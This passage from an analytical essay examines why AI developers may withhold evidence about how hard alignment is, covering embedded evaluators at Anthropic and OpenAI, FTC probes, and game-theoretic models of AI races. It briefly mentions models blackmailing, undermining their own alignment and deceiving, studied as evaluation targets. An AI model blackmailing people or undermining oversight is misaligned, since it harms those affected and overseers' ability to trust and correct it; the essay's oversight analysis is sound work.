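| Regulation | Strict limits or a halt become more likely | The case for strict rules on misalignment weakens |
| Rivals | May stop too, or may carry on and take its customers | Can copy the method and catch up |

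A developer that can prove alignment is easy may prefer to announce that its models are safe and keep the details secret, because the most convincing proof would probably include the method, which rivals could then use for free. Proof that alignment is very hard would give rivals less to copy, but it would threaten the developer's main business. These incentives favour confident claims of safety with little evidence.

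Companies do publish some bad news. Anthropic's work on blackmail by its own models is an example, and it may have helped the company's reputation for candour. But Anthropic could also report that it had fixed the fault, which made publication much less damaging than publishing proof that nobody could fix it.

A company can also publish something true but less informative than what it knows. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a lot, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain. There, the company's central estimate was just below two, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low, but that exceeding two overall seemed plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly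 two" would have told readers more than "less than two". This evidence was about research speed, but a company could describe an alignment result in the same way.

Outsiders can learn something from a company's silence if they know what tests it has run. Suppose the developer in the example publishes passes and hides alarms, and outsiders think there is an even chance that it ran the test. If they hear nothing, the probability that the system is dangerous rises from 2% to only about 3.2%. If they know it ran the test and hear nothing, they can be certain the system is dangerous. A public register of planned tests would therefore reveal a lot, even if developers didn't have to publish the results.

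Some people could profit by publishing bad news. Hirshleifer notes that Eli Whitney, who spent years defending his cotton gin patent with little success, could instead have used his early knowledge to bet on the price of cotton or land. Anyone who makes such a bet has a reason to spread the information. An outside researcher who found that alignment was very hard could bet against AI shares and publish the proof. But Whitney could bet only what he had, and many other things affected the price of cotton. The researcher would face the same limits, and company employees who traded on secret results would usually be breaking the law.

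### What outsiders could see in 2026

Independent access lets people look for evidence that a developer has little reason to find or publish. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving METR staff employee-like access. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six people work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, emphasises that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions, though it can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

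Anthropic says it can't publish everything, because some information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. Evaluators are supposed to see that information and tell the public what they conclude from it. They should own no shares in the company and not depend on it financially.

METR's November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research tested this idea. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the assessment took the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time for more than 11 weeks and included about 15 interviews with Anthropic's staff. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models. It could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

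Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Withholding that information could benefit society as well as Anthropic, since faster rivals would leave everyone less time to make AI safe. But a company that only wanted to protect its lead would redact much the same material, so readers can't tell the two motives apart. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know what kind of evidence is missing.

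Anthropic has hidden less in other reviews. METR (2025) judged that the redactions in an earlier report on sabotage risk were justified on balance. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says that the version of the February 2026 report METR saw contained five passages missing from the public one. Anthropic removed nothing from METR's October review of misalignment, though the company's own public report had left out some relevant examples. These few cases suggest that evidence about alignment may be easier to publish than evidence about how to speed up research, because it is less useful to competitors.

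OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six Apollo staff will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine their own alignment or that of their successors. Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, will spend six weeks studying how well OpenAI's alignment tests detect problems such as deception.

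Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's terms in unusual detail. OpenAI must approve the staff who take part, decides whether they get any further access, and can request redactions. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the cost of computing power. Transluce can tell the public which requests OpenAI refused and whether restrictions affected its conclusions. It can also study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but can't publish results about such models.

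That last restriction matters a lot for learning how hard alignment is. New problems may appear first in the newest models, and Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) warns that some of the most severe risks may arise inside a company long before release. The public could therefore receive accurate findings about released models without learning about a worse result from a newer one. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive Transluce's full findings, so some people responsible for oversight would know about such a result, but an outside funder or government deciding whether to support a pause might not.

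Critics say OpenAI has retreated from chief executive Sam Altman's promise to give outsiders "employee-like access". According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) also says the agreements fall short of Altman's promise, but he welcomes them because nobody was forcing OpenAI to do anything.

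The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, can force companies to hand over evidence. In October, Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* that the commission had sent formal demands to OpenAI and Anthropic. Each demand runs to more than 50 pages, according to a source cited in Bot Mutiny's *FTC Sends Civil Investigative Demands to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), and covers security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. Later that month the commission demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, on the same day the company was pitching its planned share sale to investors (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

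An investigator could compare a company's marketing with its internal documents and catch it publicly promising more safety than its own evidence supported. This would make false reassurance riskier for companies. But an investigator can't obtain the results of tests that nobody ran, and a company that expects demands for its documents has a reason to write less down. The commission also focuses on consumers, so it is unlikely to produce evidence about how hard it will be to align future systems.

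### Which remedy closes which gap

A developer may fail to run a valuable test because it costs too much, because the developer would ignore the result, or because it would rather not have the result. The next table applies several remedies to the earlier example, assuming the test costs 1 and a regulator would block the release if it learned of an alarm. Each entry is society's net gain compared with no test.

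| Remedy | Developer bears 50 of a disaster | Developer bears 15 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Public money pays for the test | 10.5 | −1 |
| The developer must report any results it has | 0 | 0 |
| Public money pays, and the developer must report results | 10.5 | 0 |
| Liability makes the developer bear 200 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| Publicly funded outsiders run the test and report the result | 10.5 | 10.5 |

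Public funding removes the cost of testing, but the money is wasted if the developer ignores an alarm. A rule requiring developers to report their results doesn't help if they never run the test, and it can discourage them from testing. A developer that bears only 15 loses 5 whenever a reported alarm stops a release, so it would refuse even a free test, which is worth −0.06 to it. A reporting rule therefore works much better alongside a requirement to test.

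Liability gives a developer a reason to test for danger and to act on the result. In the example, the developer would pay 1 for the test if it bore more than about 103 of the cost of a disaster. It would have to bear 980 for the test to be worth the full social value of 11.52 to it. However, few companies could pay for a large catastrophe, and no court could make one pay after human extinction. Liability must also cover dangers that a developer should have discovered. If it covered only known dangers, a developer that never tested would owe nothing, and even a free test would be worth −0.24 to the developer.

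With independent access, outsiders can investigate whether or not the developer wants to know, but this helps only if they can see the relevant evidence and somebody acts on it. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR can't be such a check because it has too few staff, has close ties to Anthropic, and has only authority that Anthropic can take away. The last objection seems the strongest. METR has its own funding, and says it raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, but money can't give it a right of access, though a law could.

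Outside evaluators who hold company secrets become targets for thieves. METR reported two security incidents in 2026, though it believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. This risk is a reason to require good security from evaluators, and perhaps to let fewer of them see the most dangerous information.

If five developers would each suffer the same failure before learning to prevent it, an incident report shared by the first could spare the other four. But reporting would embarrass the first developer, and it gains nothing when its rivals avoid the failure, so it may need a legal duty to report or some protection from punishment. Sharing information through a trusted intermediary can reduce the loss of secrets. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and other non-public information. METR wrote a private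 report for each company, then a public one that included non-public information only with the companies' approval. This allows comparison across companies, but they still control which non-public evidence reaches the public.

Rivals can also trade what they know. *The IAEA Solution* models a race in which the leader shares technical discoveries if the laggard agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology. The laggard can threaten to resume racing if the leader stops sharing, so the deal can work even when the leader couldn't credibly promise money. When the rewards for winning are high, the deal works only if the gap between leader and laggard is neither too large nor too small. Such a deal would give a leading developer a private reason to share some of its discoveries, but the developer might withhold those that would hurt its business.

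Another approach is the speed limit proposed by Koh and Sanguanmoo, under which a firm that privately learns of a danger can slow down without telling anyone. But their model assumes that the firm loses whenever society does, even if it loses less. The developer that bears only 15 doesn't fit this assumption, because it gains 5 by releasing a system it knows is dangerous. So a speed limit would need to be combined with enough liability to make such a release unprofitable.

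### Researchers and nonprofits have private interests too

A nonprofit doesn't need to sell AI, but its staff still have careers, reputations and beliefs to protect. A group that campaigns for a pause could lose its purpose if research showed that alignment is easy, and so could a laboratory that develops training methods if research showed that alignment is very hard. Either group can avoid such evidence without being dishonest, by choosing projects that are unlikely to show that it should close.

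In the three-world example, switching from technical research to pause advocacy after hearing the alarm would raise the chance of a good outcome by 14.75 percentage points. The head of a research group who valued keeping the group open as much as a 15-point improvement in that chance would continue the technical research anyway. The alarm would therefore be worth nothing to the head, but it would be worth 2.95 points to a funder who cared only about the outcome and could redirect the money.

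Academic credit can also lead to too much work on the same question. A team that publishes a month before its rival may get nearly all the credit, although society gets the result only a month sooner. Researchers may also prefer a dramatic demonstration of AI misbehaviour to a careful test that finds nothing, even if the test would do more to show whether alignment is easy or hard.

Evaluators have a conflict of interest, because a developer that dislikes their findings may not invite them back. They may also know the people they are judging. In a passage that Gyges quotes, METR disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Disclosure helps readers judge the risk of bias but doesn't remove it.

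Funders can change some of these incentives. They can publish the plan for a diagnostic project and commit in advance to pay the same amount whatever it finds. They can also promise staff a year or two of salary if the results show that their programme should end. If this promise cut the research group's attachment to staying open from 15 points to 5, its head would switch after the alarm.

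## When learning the answer makes things worse

Evidence about the difficulty of alignment changes both what developers know and what they expect of one another. Good's theorem, that free information never hurts on average, applies only to a single decision-maker. A developer can ignore evidence it has no use for, but its rivals may act on it, and this may start a race that none of them wanted.

### A game with two developers

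Suppose two developers each choose between restraint and racing, and let d be the probability that racing ends in disaster. The table shows one developer's payoffs in invented numbers.

| Developer's choice | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 5 | 2 − 12d |
| Race | 10 − 20d | 5 − 15d |

If alignment is easy, d is 0.1, and if it is very hard, d is 0.5. The developers think these equally likely, so they expect d to be 0.3. A developer whose rival restrains then gets 5 from restraint and 4 from racing, so mutual restraint is an equilibrium, meaning that neither developer could gain by changing its choice alone. Mutual racing is also an equilibrium. Each developer gets 5 if they settle on restraint, but only 0.5 if they settle on racing.

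Now suppose somebody publishes the true value of d. If it is 0.5, racing alone yields 0 and both developers still choose restraint. If it is 0.1, racing yields more whatever the rival does, so both race and get 3.5. The average payoff falls to 0.5 × 3.5 + 0.5 × 5 = 4.25, and the chance of disaster rises from zero to 5%. Even when alignment is easy, both would prefer mutual restraint, but neither can trust the other to give up the 8 it could get by racing alone.

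The same information helps developers who would otherwise race. If d is 0.1 with probability 0.7 and 0.5 otherwise, its expected value is 0.22. Racing alone then yields 5.6, more than the 5 from mutual restraint, so both race and get 1.7. Publishing d makes them stop when it is 0.5, which raises their average payoff to 0.7 × 3.5 + 0.3 × 5 = 3.95 and cuts the chance of disaster from 22% to 7%. Publication helps when the probability of the easy world (d = 0.1) is above 62.5%. Below that, the developers hold back without the information, and publishing it hurts them.

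If only one developer learns d in the equal-chance case, and its rival knows it has done so, the informed developer races when d is 0.1 and restrains when d is 0.5. The rival still does best to restrain. The informed developer averages 6.5 and the rival 2.9, so the secret knowledge helps the informed developer at the rival's expense.

*Value of information in noncooperative games* (2014) argues that information behaves differently in games because every player reacts to a change in what anyone knows, and because there may be several equilibria with different payoffs. Bassan, Gossner and Zamir (1997), in *'I Don't Want to Know !'*, give examples in which information helps everyone, helps only the player who receives it, helps only the other player, or hurts both.

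*Positive value of information in games* (Bassan, Gossner and colleagues, 2003) proves that players can always do at least as well with more information if a single outcome is best for all of them. The two-developer game fails to meet this condition only when d is 0.1, because each developer would then rather race alone than have both show restraint. A penalty of more than 3 for racing would remove that preference. Both developers would then show restraint whatever the value of d, and publishing it would do no harm.

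### Tests that reassure too easily

An imperfect test of d can do more harm than revealing its exact value. In the next table, the developers again start out believing that the two values of d are equally likely, and everyone sees the test result. Every test passes 95% of the time if d is 0.1.

| Chance of a pass if d is 0.5 | Chance that they race | Chance of disaster | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
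| No test | 0% | 0% | 5 |
| 80% | 0% | 0% | 5 |
| 50% | 72.5% | 17% | 2.4 |
| 10% | 52.5% | 7% | 3.9 |
| Publication of d itself | 50% | 5% | 4.25 |

The weakest test does no harm because a pass doesn't reassure developers enough for them to race. The middling test does the most harm because a pass reassures them just enough to race, even though d is still 0.5 in about a third of the cases that pass. The developers in this example interpret the result correctly, so teaching them more statistics would not help.

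A better test would help, and so would agreeing beforehand that passing this one doesn't permit anyone to go faster. Withholding passing results wouldn't work for long, because developers who knew the test had been run would assume that no announcement meant a pass.

### What models of AI races add

Formal models of AI races mostly deal with information about how capable each competitor is. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level drawn at random between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team scores 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e measures enmity.

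Suppose no team knows anyone's skill, including its own. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and each extra win is worth s × e. The cut also adds ε to the risk in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives s = μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. The table uses the paper's formulas to compare this two-team race with races in which the teams know more.

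| Enmity (e) | Range of skill (μ) | Disaster risk if nobody knows any skill level | If each team knows its own | If everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In every row of the table, the race is safest when no team knows any team's skill level, including its own. A team that knows it is weak cuts corners to have a chance of winning. If all skill levels are public, the leader cuts corners when the runner-up is close behind, choosing a safety level equal to its lead divided by e, the enmity between teams.

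The model assumes that the team with the best performance always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, let luck affect who wins. They find that when states learn each other's capabilities, those far apart compete less, but those close together cut safety drastically. Openness about rivals is more dangerous than secrecy only if small leads nearly decide the race. In the case they plot, openness becomes more dangerous once a lead equal to a tenth of the full range of safety wins about 65% of the time.

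In the historical examples, learning about a rival's progress sped up one race and might have slowed another. The United States gave its satellite programme low priority until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, then launched its own satellite within about four months. Around the same time, the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. By 1961, when Americans learned the truth, they had 40 and the Soviet Union had four. Earlier openness might have prevented some of the American build-up, but the build-up continued after Americans learned the truth, and by 1965 they had over 1,000 missiles.

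These results apply only partly to alignment difficulty, because learning about rivals shows a developer how much it could gain by cutting corners, while learning about difficulty shows it how dangerous that would be. But the two kinds of information overlap. Armstrong and colleagues note that real teams know their resources but not how hard AI is to build, so they effectively don't know their own capability. A developer that learned its alignment method was good enough would also learn that it was close to a system it could use.

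The atomic bomb is a closer historical parallel, because learning that it was feasible intensified the race to build it. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results. As the estimates narrowed and success looked likely, the United States greatly increased its spending. It went ahead with the first test even though some physicists still worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere.

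### When safer systems lead to more risk

Developers may stop being cautious if they learn that alignment is easier than they thought, or if a discovery makes it easier. In the two-developer game, a discovery that cut d from 0.3 to 0.2 would make racing attractive. The chance of disaster would rise from zero to 20%, and each developer's payoff would fall from 5 to 2. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, find a similar effect in races between states. When competitors are not using the riskiest technologies, making those technologies safer reduces the danger by less than expected, or even increases it, because states become more willing to use them.

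This can happen without a rival. *Notes on risk compensation* describes a laboratory that chooses a level of capability C after others have done an amount S of safety work:

chance of survival = e^(−C/S)

laboratory's expected payoff = chance of survival × (C + k)

Here k is how much better the laboratory considers life without AI than a catastrophe. The laboratory's best choice is C = S − k, or zero if that is negative. If it builds anything, the chance of survival is then e^(−(1 − k/S)), so more safety work lowers that chance when k is positive. In the table, k is 1 and the laboratory can use at most 3 units of capability.

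| Safety work (S) | Capability chosen (C) | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% |
| 8 | 3 | 69% |
| 30 | 3 | 90% |

Safety work lowers the chance of survival until the laboratory reaches its limit, and then starts to help. Overconfidence makes this initial harm worse. If S is 2 but the laboratory thinks it is 4, the laboratory chooses 3 units of capability, and the chance of survival falls from 61% to 22%.

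The essay's author and a commenter agree that, at the time they were writing, safety concerns were not holding developers back much. If so, good news about alignment could not have made developers much less cautious. This is probably the best general reply to the fear that good news would do harm. It is a less complete answer now that developers have begun to discuss slowing down, and it would fail if they started to hold back a lot. Developers who wanted to keep holding back after good news would then need an agreement that stays in force when the danger looks smaller.

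### Solving the problems that leaders can see

In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, Wei Dai (2025) argues that solving some safety problems can do harm by hastening the use of AI. A problem is legible if company leaders and policymakers can understand it well enough that they are unlikely to deploy a system, or allow others to, until someone solves it. An AI that helps terrorists make biological weapons is an example. Illegible problems are obscure or fall into a common blind spot, so leaders may deploy AI before anyone solves them.

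Suppose researchers will need five years to solve an illegible problem, and leaders will deploy AI as soon as the legible ones are solved. If extra work solves the legible problems in four years instead of six, leaders will deploy AI a year before the illegible problem is solved instead of a year after. Wei Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems has low or even negative value for preventing extinction, and that making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it.

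This favours diagnostic work that uncovers hidden difficulty, but people could draw the wrong conclusion from the result. Wei Dai thinks MIRI focuses too much on the danger that misaligned AI will take over. If a breakthrough seemed to remove that danger, the public would see no reason left to hold AI back, even if other serious problems were unsolved. A campaign for a pause has the same weakness if it depends entirely on alignment being hard.

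One commenter doubted that leaders would delay deployment over any problem, since the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after xAI's chatbot Grok had called itself "MechaHitler". Wei Dai replied that the argument could apply to whichever problems do delay deployment. Anthropic's delay of its next model suggests that some do.

Another commenter pointed out that much useful work on legible problems doesn't make models arrive sooner. A mediocre description of how a model should behave would be very unlikely to make Anthropic slow down, so improving that description makes the model safer without speeding up its release. The same commenter argued that problems are easiest to solve once they are visible, because researchers can then experiment on them. Wei Dai also mentions an older counterargument from Paul Christiano that people may have to solve legible problems,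 such as aligning current models, before they can solve less legible ones.

These objections greatly narrow the argument. It applies only when a visible problem is holding up deployment, solving it won't help with the hidden problems, and the hidden problems need more time. Few projects clearly meet these conditions, and they are hard to identify because the hidden problems are by definition obscure. Wei Dai's follow-up, *Problems I've tried to legibilize*, suggests a response that doesn't require identifying such projects. Researchers could persuade leaders that there are probably important problems that neither the leaders nor their advisers can see, so it is risky to decide based on the visible ones alone.

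### When the news is bad

Proof that alignment is very hard could lead people to give up. In the two-developer game, if d is 0.5 and each developer expects the other to race anyway, both race and get −2.5. If they respond to bad news this way, publishing d lowers their average payoff from 5 to 0.5, a much larger loss than good news causes. People have less reason to despair if they have something useful to do, so it would help to prepare a halt before anyone knows whether it is needed.

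Bad news may also drive out careful developers and leave AI to those who don't believe the news. Suppose five developers hear that alignment is very hard, and each has an independent 20% chance of dismissing the news and carrying on. The chance that at least one carries on is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. If stronger evidence cut each developer's chance of dismissing the news to 5%, that figure would fall to about 23%. A commenter on *Notes on risk compensation* similarly argues that narrowing the differences in how people judge the risk makes it less likely that someone who sees no danger will press ahead.

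Losing the careful developers, like a failed moratorium, does limited damage if alignment really is very hard, but it does more if alignment is only moderately hard and the evidence makes it look harder than it is.

Negative results can also end a line of research too early. An essay quoted in a comment on Wei Dai's post recounts that Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert pointed out in 1969 that perceptrons, a simple kind of neural network, couldn't learn a basic logical function. According to the essay, this stopped research on neural networks for ten years. Networks with more layers can learn the function, using a training method called backpropagation. Another commenter adds that the modern version of backpropagation existed by 1970, but nobody applied it to neural networks until 1982.

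The result was correct, but people applied it too broadly. A proof that one kind of system can't be aligned might similarly lead funders to abandon alignment research altogether. Researchers can guard against this by stating exactly which assumptions a negative result depends on, and funders can keep paying a few people to look for ways around it.

### Evidence that divides people

Good evidence can push people further apart if they disagree about whether to trust its source. Suppose two people each think there is a 50% chance that alignment is easy, and a developer publishes a study concluding that it is. One trusts the developer and thinks the study is four times as likely to appear if alignment is easy, so their probability rises to 80%. The other thinks companies publish such studies mainly to hide trouble and that this one is twice as likely to appear if alignment is very hard, so their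 probability falls to 33%.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that even people trying to act responsibly are likely to disagree about what is safe. If one political party adopted the view that alignment was easy and another that it was hard, new evidence might change few minds. But the views of the two camps in the 2023 forecasting debate did not move further apart. Opponents can reduce the risk by designing a test together and agreeing beforehand how to interpret the results.

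### Common knowledge and the chance of a halt

Bad news can also make restraint easier, because a developer then needs less trust in its rival. When the developers in the game expect d to be 0.3, restraint is the better choice only if the rival has more than about a 68% chance of showing restraint. If they learn that d is 0.5, that threshold falls to about 23%. If they learn that d is 0.1, restraint is not the better choice even if the rival is certain to show it.

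For this to work, the news must be common knowledge, meaning everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Suppose both developers have privately learned that d is 0.5, but each thinks there is an 80% chance the other still believes it is 0.1 and will race. Each then sees at most a 20% chance that the other will hold back, so both race. Neither would learn anything new about d from a public announcement, but the announcement could stop the race. Publishing proof that alignment is very hard may therefore be necessary for a halt even if every important developer already suspects it.

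*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines when firms that care only about profit would slow down without government intervention. Two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed pace. Once the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, a disaster could end both firms' profits, and the risk generally grows with the gap. The paper mainly studies equilibria in which firms respond only to the current state of the race. If the danger is low, racing is the only such equilibrium. If it is intermediate, the firms may either race or keep pace with safety research. If it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium.

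Part of their analysis compares racing forever with advancing together at the speed of safety research. Racing is no better for the firms when:

effective rate of disaster ≥ (1 − g) × (α − β)

Here g is the speed of safety research as a share of the fastest possible speed of AI development, α is how fast a firm's profits grow with its own capability, and β is how fast they fall as its rival advances. The right-hand side is the profit growth the firms give up by slowing down. If safety research moves half as fast as AI can develop, and α − β is 10% a year, the threshold is a disaster rate of 5% a year.

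The model also implies that "alignment is hard" can mean either that unsafe systems are more dangerous than people thought, which favours restraint because the rate of disaster is higher, or that safety research is slow, which favours racing because firms that hold back must give up more growth. Evidence of danger would therefore help advocates of a halt more than evidence of slow progress alone.

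*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the bleaker conclusion that, because a catastrophe would hit every competitor whoever caused it, the danger does not affect each one's decision and the fear of being beaten dominates. In the two-developer game, this is roughly right when the rival is certain to race, because a developer then gains 3 − 3d by racing too, which is positive even when d is 0.5. But when the rival will restrain, raising d from 0.1 to 0.5 turns a gain of 3 from racing into a loss of 5. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing is also against a competitor's own interest because it makes opponents more likely to race.

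People may race even when they know the danger. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants' attitudes to risk did not significantly predict their later unsafe choices once the researchers accounted for their position in the race and earlier events. Participants could keep making unsafe choices even when they faced substantial risk themselves. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* suggests that officials, too, could tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

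Even competitors who want to stop need some way to check on one another. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) points out that developers can train models in secret and copy them, and that each competitor has a strong incentive to break an agreement once the others hold back. Common knowledge of the danger reduces the trust needed for a halt, but in the game some trust is still needed, and verification would have to provide it.

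### When to hold a result back

Delaying a result is easiest to defend when publishing it would end restraint that an agreement could soon protect. In the equal-chance version of the game, publishing d before the developers accept a penalty for racing lowers each one's average payoff by 0.75, while publishing it afterwards does no harm. A delay of a few months for this purpose seems reasonable if an outside body holds the result and everyone knows when it will come out. Researchers also have good reason to check a surprising result before publishing it, and to withhold details that would help people build more capable systems or bypass safeguards. They can usually publish their conclusion without those details.

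It is much harder to justify hiding good news indefinitely to keep others cautious. This works only if the others are holding back. In the version of the game where they race without the information, hiding it lowers each player's average payoff by 2.25. The leading developers of late 2026 have accepted only short delays, so they are closer to racing than to holding back. This favours publishing, at least until developers show more restraint that good news could undermine.

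Hiding bad news to prevent despair also prevents the common knowledge that a halt in AI development may need. A developer that could decide alone when the world was ready for the news would have a reason to keep waiting, since the news might stop its work.

Secrecy also damages trust. Armstrong and colleagues, whose model often favours secrecy, concede that it can make agreements between teams harder to reach. Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for a time, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds. People who discover that researchers hid one result may doubt the next, even if it is a true warning. If that doubt halved the chance that the funder in the three-world example acted on the alarm, the alarm would be worth about 1.5 percentage points instead of 2.95.
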